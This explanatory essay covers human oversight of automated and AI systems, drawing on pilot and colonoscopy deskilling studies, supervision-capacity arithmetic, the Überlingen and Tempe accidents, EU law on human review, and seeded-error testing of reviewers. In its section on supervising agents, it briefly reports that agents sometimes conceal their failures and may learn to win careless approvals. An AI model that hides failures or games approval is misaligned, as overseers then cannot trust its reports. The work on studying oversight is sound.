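*Situation awareness* means knowing what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. According to Bainbridge, operators who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who suddenly has to take over from a computer doesn't have time to do this.

Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris showed in 1995 that this can happen within a single experiment. Participants made navigation decisions with an expert system, an early form of AI that applies written rules. The researchers compared five levels of automation, from no help to a system that decided by itself. When the system failed, people who had relied on more automation tended to take longer to decide, and they had understood the situation less well before the failure. The experiment was too short for skill decay to explain the result.

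In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a system as more automated if it did more of a given step or took over later steps, such as choosing an action as well as analysing information. They then calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1:

| What the experiments measured | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
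|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation therefore tended to improve performance in routine operation and worsen it when the automation failed. The best-known finding is that the harm is greatest when a machine goes from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90. This is much weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six appear to have measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both.

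The other averages also have limits. The researchers ranked conditions by whether their differences were statistically significant, so the correlations don't show how much worse people did. They also treated following wrong advice as a sign of lost awareness, although people may follow it because they doubt themselves. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments. In a reply to another researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that anyone can use such data to predict performance in a reasonably complex system. Designers can use the meta-analysis as a reason to test what happens after a failure, but not to estimate how bad the effects will be.

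### What pilots forgot

Skills fade at different rates. In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. Their hand-eye skills had held up well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Casner and colleagues tested whether the same happens to pilots who fly constantly but leave much of the work to automation. Their 16 pilots had flown almost 18,000 hours on average. Most could still handle the aircraft well by hand. During the arrival, they strayed from 10% of their assigned altitudes, compared with 2% on autopilot, and almost never left their course.

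They had more trouble when they had to navigate without the flight computer:

| Navigation task | Pilots who made a significant error |
|---|---|
| Flying to a radio beacon | 1 of 16 |
| Setting the course for the final approach | 4 of 16 |
| Finding the point at which to abandon the landing | 7 of 16 |
| Flying the correct heading afterwards | 6 of 16 |

Only one pilot made no navigation errors. Most could still operate the old equipment, but many lost track of where they were and what they had to do next.

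The researchers also made instruments fail after secretly turning off the automatic warnings. The pilots were good at noticing the faults but much worse at working out what to do about them. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots said something was wrong, but 12 strayed from their altitude, including all five who did not check the other altimeters. When every airspeed reading became unreliable, 15 of the 16 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, and half the group set it off at least four times.

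The study can't prove that automation caused these weaknesses, because it had no comparison group from less automated aircraft and no earlier results from the same pilots on these tests. But all 16 pilots had trained extensively in the older form of navigation and none still practised it, so forgetting is a likely explanation.

Among 16 pilots, those whose thoughts wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, but with so few pilots the true value could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots who mentally follow the computer's work maintain their own skills. Alternatively, people who concentrate well may simply navigate better.

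### Doctors after months with AI

The most widely discussed recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that may become cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined how 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without the AI before and after the centres introduced it.

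Endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before AI was introduced, and in 22.4% of the 648 they performed without AI in the three months afterwards. This was a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

Many things besides the AI could have changed between the two periods. Sánchez lists general trends, the season and the mix of patients. The centres' workload also nearly doubled, to 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those done with AI, and hurried doctors may find less.

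A later trial in Norway found no such fall. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 13 doctors who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, a substitute for how often they found adenomas that doesn't require a laboratory test.

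| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI was removed. For the experienced doctors, the trial doesn't rule out a fall of up to about five percentage points, which would be somewhat smaller than the Polish effect. The inexperienced doctors were still learning, which could have hidden a loss, and three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase. This trial had no separate control group either.

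Both results could be correct. In Poland, the date of the examination determined whether doctors used AI, so they kept switching between working with and without it. The Norwegian doctors stopped using it altogether. If AI makes doctors search less carefully for a while but doesn't make them forget how, the effect could appear in Poland and fade in Norway. That would be a problem of attention, and a course in recognising adenomas would do little to fix it.

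AI might also help people learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better on quality measures, but it studied only six doctors. The colonoscopy evidence so far is weak support for the claim that AI makes experienced doctors lose their skill, but it does give hospitals a good reason to keep measuring how well doctors perform without AI.

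### Does supervising AI agents have the same effects?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer". This is a position paper and reports no new experiment. The evidence it cites differs a good deal from claim to claim:

| Claim | Main evidence |
|---|---|
| Users stop looking closely at what they approve | Accounts from users and companies |
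| Developers take shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will follow its plan | Research with experienced developers who supervise coding agents |
| Agents sometimes conceal their failures | Experiments with agents |
| Using AI weakens critical thinking | Research on AI more generally, including brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model |
| Supervisors lose awareness and skill | Mostly research on older automation |
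| Careless approvals become training data and make agents better at winning approval | None yet; the researchers describe a possible feedback loop |

Anthropic's testers rejected fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, which is consistent with falling attention, but this evidence covers only hours of work. Mitchell and colleagues cite no experiment that tests whether people get worse at supervising agents over months.

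Their slogan also makes the cause of skill loss unclear. A developer who no longer writes code may forget how, whether or not she reviews the agent's work. She needs to write some code herself, and reviewing less would not help.

Bainbridge's argument is strongest for systems that rarely fail. A developer whose agent makes an obvious mistake every ten minutes gets plenty of practice at spotting such mistakes, but she would get almost none with an agent that deletes the wrong database once a year. As agents become more reliable, more of their users will lack this practice.

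Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that judging a search result is much easier than keeping track of an agent through a plan with many steps. That explains why adapting may be harder, but only studies that follow the same people over time could show whether they adapt.

### How many systems one person can supervise

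An organisation can calculate a ceiling on the number of systems one person can supervise. Suppose a warehouse robot can safely run for 8 minutes unattended and then needs 2 minutes of a person's time. If *U* is the unattended time and *A* the attention each intervention takes, the ceiling is

(*U* + *A*) / *A* = (8 + 2) / 2 = 5 robots

While she helps one robot for two minutes, the other four keep running, and each needs her just as she finishes with the one before. This works only if the requests arrive at perfectly even intervals. In the next table, both times vary randomly around the same averages (with exponential distributions), and a robot stops and waits if she is busy.

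| Robots | Share of time she is busy | Average wait | Requests that wait over 2 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38% | 0.4 minutes | 7% |
| 3 | 55% | 0.9 minutes | 17% |
| 4 | 69% | 1.6 minutes | 29% |
| 5 | 80% | 2.5 minutes | 42% |

Five robots may be a sensible number if waiting is harmless, but even two may be too many if she has to start helping within two minutes to prevent damage. If a network fault stopped all five at once, the last one would wait eight minutes.

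Attention time has to include the time the operator needs to understand what a robot was doing. If that adds a minute, each intervention takes three minutes and the maximum number of robots she can oversee falls to three. The calculation also leaves out failures that don't produce a request, which she can find only by spending more time looking.

Longer unattended runs can raise the number of machines one person can oversee, but that isn't always useful. If each robot runs for 58 minutes and then needs 2 minutes of help, one operator can handle at most 30. She would then deal with each robot once an hour and know very little about any of them. With coding agents, the limit may not rise at all, because the review may grow with the work. If an agent works for 40 minutes and its output takes 20 minutes to review, one person can oversee at most three agents. If it works for 80 minutes and the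 review takes 40, the limit is still three.

### Rotation, practice and hiring

Rotation and breaks are the best-supported remedies for falling attention. European rules, for example, normally limit airport security staff to 20 minutes of continuous X-ray screening. That suits the job because each bag is checked separately. Refinery operators who rotated every 20 minutes would spend much of that time finding out what the plant is doing, so longer shifts with an overlap would make more sense there. Neither kind of rotation preserves skill if everyone on the rota only watches.

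*Scheduled manual work* preserves skill if it includes the right tasks. Bainbridge suggests a short period of hands-on control in every shift. Eleven of Casner's pilots turned off the autopilot at least sometimes to stay in practice, but they kept the display that showed them how to steer. None practised navigating without the computer, the task they did worst. An organisation should therefore make people practise the decisions that the machine normally makes. The bank employee could investigate a few payments each week without seeing the software's rating.

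How often people need this is less clear. American rules let pilots fly alone in clear weather after almost two years without flying, but let them fly on instruments after a gap of only six months, because the mental skills fade faster. Nobody has worked out equivalent intervals for most jobs that involve reviewing AI.

Manual practice on real cases can also harm people. In the Swedish mammography trial, AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than standard reading. If radiologists read one mammogram in ten without AI to stay in practice, they would find about 14 fewer cancers per 100,000 women. They could avoid much of that loss by checking those mammograms with the AI after their own reading and before reporting a result, though they might search less carefully if they knew an AI check would follow.

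*Simulated failures* let people practise on events that are too rare or too dangerous to wait for. Bainbridge notes that a very simple simulator can teach people how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to practise fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies for solving problems. Seven of Casner's pilots had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their regular training, but they handled the failures in the study no better than the others. The researchers suspect that the training covered only a few familiar failures. Trainers should therefore vary the fault and introduce it without warning.

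Mitchell and colleagues also propose planting known errors in an agent's real output, and giving reviewers who miss them a break, different work or retraining. Bainbridge warns that artificially making a computer fail more often would destroy operators' trust in it. Organizations might avoid this by telling reviewers that some errors are planted and not counting them as the system's own mistakes, but neither paper tests the idea.

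Returning part of the task to the person may preserve both awareness and skill. In the experiment reported in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (Endsley and Kaber, 1999), people recovered better from a failure if they had still been helping to carry out the task. However, performance on ordinary days is usually worse. Suppose a fully automated system makes 20 minor mistakes a year and has 10 serious failures, 6 of which the operators mishandle. If the operators keep part of the task, there are 50 minor mistakes, but they mishandle only 3 of the serious failures. The change prevents 3 mishandled failures and adds 30 minor mistakes, so it is worthwhile only if a mishandled failure does more than ten times as much harm as a minor mistake.

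*Hiring people specifically to review* can solve motivation problems. Mitchell and colleagues recommend choosing reviewers who know the subject, who don't benefit when an output is approved, and whose targets don't reward speed over scrutiny. They cite no trial showing that such reviewers catch more errors. A full-time reviewer does none of the underlying work, so her skill may decay faster than that of a colleague who reviews one day a week.

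Monitoring can be an unattractive job. Bainbridge describes monitoring without the skill to take over as very boring but very responsible. She knew of one plant where managers had to be present at night, or the operators would switch it to manual control. An organisation can hire experienced people to monitor, but they learned their skills by doing the job before it was automated. If every employer automates the junior work, there will eventually be nobody with that experience to hire.

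## Giving the person authority and deciding who answers for failures

A skilled and attentive reviewer can still fail to prevent harm if nobody has settled whether the reviewer's decision or the machine's takes priority. A right to override therefore needs a rule for which decision to follow when the two conflict. Aviation adopted a clear rule after 71 people died in a mid-air collision near Überlingen in southern Germany.

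### Two instructions seven seconds apart

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane were heading for the same point at 36,000 feet. Both had a collision-avoidance system called TCAS. When two aircraft with TCAS come too close, their units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets an instruction to climb and the other to descend. A controller in Zurich was also responsible for keeping the aircraft apart. He was covering two workstations while a colleague rested, and noticed the danger too late to keep the planes the prescribed distance apart.

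The German air accident investigators reconstructed the last minute in the BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:49 | The controller tells the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS instructs the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 21:35:10 | TCAS instructs the Boeing crew to descend faster |
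| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew reports its descent, but the controller does not take it in |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the system was calling for a climb. Another pilot replied that the controller was guiding them down, and the crew continued to descend.

The crews would probably have avoided the collision if both had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller. TCAS would have moved the aircraft apart. If the crews had followed only the controller, the Boeing would have stayed at 36,000 feet and passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev.

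The BFU found that the rules on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. The system's guide for pilots called it a "back-up" to air traffic control, according to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, so a crew could reasonably have thought the controller took priority. In 2001, a Japanese crew had also followed a controller's instruction instead of the one from TCAS and narrowly missed another airliner.

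In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, gave TCAS priority over air traffic controllers. Pilots must follow its instruction even if a controller says otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. They must also tell the controller as soon as they can, and the controller must then stop telling them to climb or descend until they report that the danger has passed.

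Putting the machine first makes sense here because TCAS instructs both crews at once, whereas a controller has to speak to them in turn and doesn't know what TCAS has told them. FlightGlobal quotes the BFU's explanation that the system is designed to allow only one response to its instruction, which is to follow it. If one crew doesn't, it can become dangerous for the other crew to follow theirs.

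A bank needs a rule like this too, although it has more time. Suppose an employee lifts a freeze on a customer's account and the fraud software reimposes it an hour later. The bank has to decide in advance whether the employee's decision stands and what new evidence can reopen the case, because otherwise the customer's access to her money depends on whether the employee or the software acted last.

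### Overrides that staff rarely use, or use badly

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested how professionals use the power to override a biased AI. Its experiment (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*) included 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to.

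The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more. A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third got advice from an AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest got advice from one that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

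The warning did not detectably change how closely people followed the advice. Whichever AI they had, participants chose an applicant it rated two grades above the other only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

| Average result per chosen applicant | No AI | With AI advice | If they had always followed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lending, biased AI (points repaid) | 109 | 110 | 120 |
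| Lending, fair AI (points repaid) | 109 | 107 | 115 |
| Hiring, biased AI (sums solved) | 59 | 60 | 65 |
| Hiring, fair AI (sums solved) | 59 | 60 | 61 |

The AI's advice still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they somewhat favoured women and Germans. The preference for women disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the biased one, according to the conference paper *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. The longer report finds this reversal mainly among male participants. The biased AI also made people choose Italians less often. The fair AI did not remove German participants' preference for Germans.

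Gaudeul and colleagues rightly conclude that human oversight did not prevent discrimination, in the sense that participants with the biased AI treated Italians worse than participants without any AI did. But the participants with the biased AI also rejected nearly half of its strongest recommendations, so it would probably have discriminated more if it had decided alone. By overriding it, they seem to have reduced both the bias and the accuracy of the decisions. The loss of accuracy may be smaller than the table suggests, because the researchers trained the AI on these same applicants and had no separate test set.

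In interviews afterwards, 13 of the professionals explained how they would decide at work. Several put their employer's policy ahead of their own view of what was fair, and one said, "A bank is there to make money, not to help people." They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override. These interviews make it plausible that employees would go along with a biased system if it served the company's aims, but the experiment did not vary an employer's instructions, so it can't show how often this happens.

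Real workplaces provide better evidence of pressure. In the Polish employment offices described earlier, advisers changed the category assigned by the algorithm in fewer than one case in a hundred. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, reported in 2015 that advisers feared trouble with their supervisors and assumed the computer was objective. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, targets for the number of cases had a similar effect.

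Fear of blame can make a reviewer agree with the machine even when he thinks it is probably wrong. Suppose a bank considers a wrongful freeze and a missed fraud equally harmful, so it wants its employee to reject any freeze that is more likely wrong than right. If he approves a wrongful freeze, the customer complains about the software. If he lets a fraud through, he faces a disciplinary hearing, which he minds ten times as much as the complaint. It is then in his interest to reject a freeze only when he is more than 91% (10/11) sure the payment is legitimate.

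Gaudeul and colleagues recommend that organisations document overrides, ask for reasons and review them for bias. This would help to catch a recruiter who overrides the machine to discriminate. But if staff have to explain only their overrides, agreeing with the machine becomes even easier by comparison. An organisation should therefore examine a sample of agreements just as closely as overrides, and judge both by the evidence the employee had at the time.

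### What Article 14 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, including those used for hiring and credit scoring and many used by police. The bank's fraud software would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's credit-scoring category excludes fraud detection.

Article 14 mainly governs design. The supplier must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The supplier can build them into the system, specify measures for the organisation using it to carry out, or do both.

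The article then lists what the system must enable the overseer to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. The examples are about software that ranks job applicants.

| The overseer must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for faults | The supplier discloses that it tested the software on few applicants with foreign degrees |
| Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Training shows recruiters cases in which others followed a wrong ranking |
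| Interpret its output correctly | The recruiter knows whether a score of 80 is a probability or a rank |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The recruiter can interview an applicant whom the software ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | The recruiter can halt automatic rejections before the emails go out |

For systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, a further safeguard bars the organisation from acting on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. In effect, if one of the two disagrees, the organisation cannot act. Where EU or national lawmakers consider two checks disproportionate, they can waive the requirement for police, migration and border authorities.

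Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority is the most relevant requirement to the Polish advisers' problem, because it would be hard to claim that staff have authority if a manager forbids overrides. Breaching these duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

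A 2026 amendment postponed the EU duties to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

The duty about over-reliance is probably the weakest of these. In Skitka's follow-up to the flight experiment, explaining over-reliance errors to students reduced one kind but not the other. Article 14 also sets no minimum share of errors that people must catch, so a supplier can provide every feature in the table without showing that anyone will notice a wrong ranking. The Act's approach is "at best, empirically naïve", according to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, a review by researchers in psychology, philosophy and law.

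### When a person's involvement is more than a formality

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

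Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a decision still counts as solely automated if staff routinely apply the machine's result without any real influence on it. A lender can't pay someone to click "confirm" on every refusal and then claim that a person decided. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

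The Court of Justice of the EU went further in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-rating agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave it a poor score for her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to refusal almost every time. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the agency and the lender could split the work so that neither owed the applicant the protections of Article 22.

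Uber dismissed drivers for alleged fraud and said that its staff had reviewed the decisions. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that their involvement was little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown what the reviewers were qualified to judge, and they had not spoken to the drivers.

Regulators have since paid more attention to reviewers' working conditions. In 2025 the Dutch data protection authority published draft guidance covering the reviewer, the design of the software and the organisation's procedures, and warned that time pressure can make a review meaningless. Britain wrote the test into its own version of the GDPR the same year, so a decision counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement".

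None of these tests sets a numerical threshold. If a lender's staff override the score in only 2 of 1,000 cases, a court may suspect that the score decides everything, but that much agreement might be justified if the score is very accurate. The lender would have a stronger defence if it tracked error detection, as the European Data Protection Supervisor's 2026 checklist suggests, and could show that staff override wrong scores much more often than correct ones.

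### The dispute over requiring a person

Accuracy is only one of the reasons supporters give for mandatory oversight. A loan officer can hear an applicant explain that she missed three payments because she was in hospital, and take this into account even if the scoring system has no field for it. If he refuses the loan, he can explain why and answer for the decision later. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several such roles and argue that lawmakers should specify which one they want a person to fill.

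These arguments support giving someone time, information and authority, but they don't justify a rule that merely requires a person to be present. A loan officer who never hears from applicants can't listen to their reasons, and one who can't change a refusal can't treat an unusual case differently. Holding the officer responsible is fair only if he could have acted otherwise.

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) makes the best-known case against such rules. Green examined 41 policies and found that they assign people tasks that, according to the evidence, people mostly cannot do. He also argues that the policies make things worse by legitimising flawed systems. An agency that could not defend letting an algorithm decide who goes to jail can say that a judge has the final word, and keep using the algorithm without correcting its faults.

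Green proposes moving the burden from the individual to the institution. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review and reject that justification.

This is a better test than asking whether a person is present, but an agency that can't produce the evidence goes back to unaided officials, who may do worse. The earlier study's estimates suggest that most bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm. A fair version of Green's rule would therefore hold the old procedure to the same standard as the new one. Gaudeul and colleagues add that institutional oversight can also fail if the institution's own norms are biased.

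Under Article 22 of the GDPR, adding a reviewer who meets the test may reduce a customer's rights. The decision is no longer solely automated, so the article's right to contest it may no longer apply, even if the reviewer often misses errors. Legislators could avoid this by letting people contest any significant decision that relies on a machine, whether or not an employee reviewed it first.

In-Mind reports strong evidence that people trust a reviewed system without knowing whether the review works, which makes Green's worry about legitimacy more serious. In a growing number of studies, people felt more comfortable with AI in fields such as medicine when a human took part. They assumed that a person would catch mistakes, show empathy, explain the result or be open to persuasion, and these assumptions can persist even when the doctor has no power to change the diagnosis.

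Many of these studies ask people to imagine a situation, so they are weaker evidence of what patients do in a real hospital. Involving a person also does not remove all doubt. In 2024, Moritz Reis and colleagues published two experiments in which 2,280 participants rated identical medical advice as less reliable when they believed it came from a physician working with AI rather than a physician alone. Still, a company can gain some trust by adding a reviewer without improving any decisions, so customers' confidence is not evidence that the review works. It would be more honest to tell customers what the reviewer can change and how many errors she has caught in tests.

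### Who answered for the death in Tempe

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that blame for an automated system's failure tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if that person had little control over the system. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she compares the operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. By taking the blame, the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

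The Uber test-car death in Tempe is a good test of this claim because investigators looked closely at both the operator and the company. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a dark road, away from any crossing, when the car hit her on 18 March 2018. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed what happened:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
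| 5.2 to 1.5 | The software repeatedly changes its classification, discarding the record of her movement each time |
| 1.2 | It recognises the danger but waits one second, a delay meant to prevent braking for false alarms |
| 0.2 | An alert sounds and the car begins to slow down |
| 0.02 | The operator takes hold of the steering wheel |

The alert came a fifth of a second before impact, too late for anyone to respond. But the operator's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert, and she could have braked at any time. According to the NTSB, she looked up from the television show on her phone only about a second before the crash. Her lawyers later said she was only listening to the show and had been looking at a work device. Tempe police calculated that an attentive driver could have stopped more than 12 metres short of Herzberg.

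The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, but also described how Uber had made distraction likely and dangerous. Uber had recently cut the crew of each car from two people to one. It filmed its operators but seldom checked the recordings, and it did little to counter the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually works. It had also switched off the Volvo's built-in emergency braking while its own software was driving. Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash with that braking on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17. The NTSB also criticised Arizona for supervising such tests too little.

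In 2019 prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator was charged with negligent homicide in 2020, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's account fits the prosecutions well, since only the operator faced charges although the NTSB had found serious failings at Uber. It fits less well on the question of control, because the operator could have looked at the road, even though she could not change the software or the staffing. She was partly to blame, and the problem is that no one else was held criminally responsible. Uber did face other consequences, as it settled with Herzberg's family and suspended its tests.

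After the Überlingen collision, by contrast, the final investigation criticised Skyguide, the Swiss company that employed the controller, more widely than anyone else, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. The company had tolerated single-person night shifts for years. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of its employees, including three managers, of negligent homicide. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision had killed the controller in 2004.

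Courts can therefore hold people other than the nearest operator responsible, but they can do so more easily when it is clear who made the earlier decisions. An organisation can record who made each decision before the system goes into use. In Uber's case, the record would have named whoever approved the one-second delay, the disabled brakes and the move to a single operator. The record should also name a manager who must act when an operator reports that she can no longer do the job safely. The operator needs the right to stop the car while she waits for an answer.

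## Testing whether the human check works

The bank can't judge its employee by how often he approves freezes. If he approves 97%, he may be rejecting the 3% that are wrongful, or rejecting 3% at random. To tell the difference, the bank has to know which freezes were wrongful. With real cases, it may not find out for months, if ever. It can avoid this problem by adding made-up cases in which it knows the freeze is wrongful.

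### Planting errors among real cases

A *seeded error* is a known error that an organisation places among real cases to measure whether the reviewer catches it.

The bank first needs realistic errors. It could take wrongful freezes from its records, such as the one on the customer who was paying her builder, and change the names and amounts. But its records contain only the mistakes that somebody noticed, which are probably easier to spot than the rest, so it should add some found through complaints or an outside audit. A fraud specialist with plenty of time should confirm that each planted freeze is wrong and that the employee could discover this from the information he has. The specialist should also check a random sample of ordinary freezes, because the bank can't count false overrides without knowing which freezes were justified.

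Next, the bank decides how often to plant errors. If the employee sees 200 proposals a day and about four are wrongful, planting two more a day raises the share of wrongful proposals from 2% to 3% and gives the bank 100 results in 50 working days. Planting 20 a day would produce 100 results in a week, but it would raise the share to 11%, so the employee's task during the test would differ from the normal one.

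The bank should tell employees that it runs tests, since they may resent discovering a secret one, but it shouldn't tell them when. The planted cases should arrive at random times and look like real ones. Employees will recognize a planted case if, for example, the customer's account history goes back only a few days. Afterwards, the bank can ask employees to pick out the planted cases from a mixed list. If they do much better than chance, the test results overstate how well they check real cases.

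For each planted error, the bank records whether the employee rejected the freeze, how long he took and what reason he gave. An employee who rejects the freeze because of a spelling mistake in the payee's name has not caught the planted error. The bank should compare both his typical and his slower response times with the time budget.

Finally, the test must not cause harm. The software has to intercept the employee's decision before it takes effect, so that approving a planted freeze doesn't freeze anyone's account. It also has to keep planted cases out of the fraud statistics and the next version's training data. In a hospital, a planted tumour must never reach a patient's record. Someone who knows about the test should be on call in case a reviewer phones the police about a planted case.

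### Imaginary bombs in real luggage

Many airports run a test like this all day. Software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer, or screener, reports it. This *threat image projection* also gives screeners feedback, which they would otherwise seldom get because real bombs are rare. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who score below a minimum to retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

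Screeners typically detect 80% to 90% of the projected threats. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found a rate of 88% at one European airport. They also asked 51 of its screeners to rate 600 of the images, and the screeners considered 34% of them unrealistic. A weapon might appear to pass through the heel of a shoe, or lie on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would put it. The share rated unrealistic was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected onto bags.

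Unrealistic images are generally easier to detect, so the 88% probably overstates how many real threats these screeners would find. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, because those who do well on projected threats also do better in certification tests. Riz à Porta and colleagues recommend projecting more of the threats into bags, but keeping some on trays so that screeners don't stop looking there.

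Undercover tests can produce far worse results. In 2015 ABC News reported that American inspectors had carried fake explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the inspectors tested whole checkpoints, including body scans and searches, and may have known the weak points. But projected images test only whether a screener recognises a threat on a screen, and a checkpoint can fail in other ways. The bank should likewise check occasionally that when its employee rejects a freeze, the customer's account stays open.

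### People miss more when errors are rare

The frequency of planted errors matters because people search differently when there is rarely anything to find. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in cluttered pictures. When half of the pictures contained a tool, people missed 7% of the tools. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30% and were much quicker to decide that a picture contained no tool.

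An auditor who tested these people on a set of cases where half were wrong would find that they catch 93% of errors. In a job where one case in 100 is wrong, they would catch 70%. If that job produced 1,000 errors a year, the auditor would expect them to miss 70, but they would miss 300.

Trained staff show the same effect. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, tested 125 new American screeners on simulated bags. The screeners detected a larger share of the threats when half of the bags contained one than when at most 5% did. They were also better at detecting rare threats after a period of frequent threats with feedback than before it, though practice may explain part of that gain.

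The rarity of each kind of error also matters. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a smartphone game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They had also had less practice with the rarest items, which may explain some of the difference. Still, a bank that plants the same kind of error every time will learn little about how well its reviewers catch unusual ones.

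People raise more false alarms when the errors they are looking for are very common. Schneier (2010), in *The Limits of Visual Inspection*, quotes an experiment in which this happened when 98% of simulated bags contained a threat. A test with very many errors may therefore overstate how often reviewers wrongly override the system, as well as how often they catch its errors.

Testing with errors planted as rarely as real ones occur can take a long time. If one output in 1,000 is wrong and a reviewer sees 200 a day, planting errors at that rate gives one a week, so collecting 100 results takes about two years. Twenty reviewers could collect them in five weeks. A smaller team has to plant errors more often and should report the frequency alongside the catch rate. It could also test at two frequencies. If reviewers catch 85% of errors when 10% of cases are wrong and 75% when 2% are, the team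 should expect a catch rate below 75% when 0.1% are wrong.

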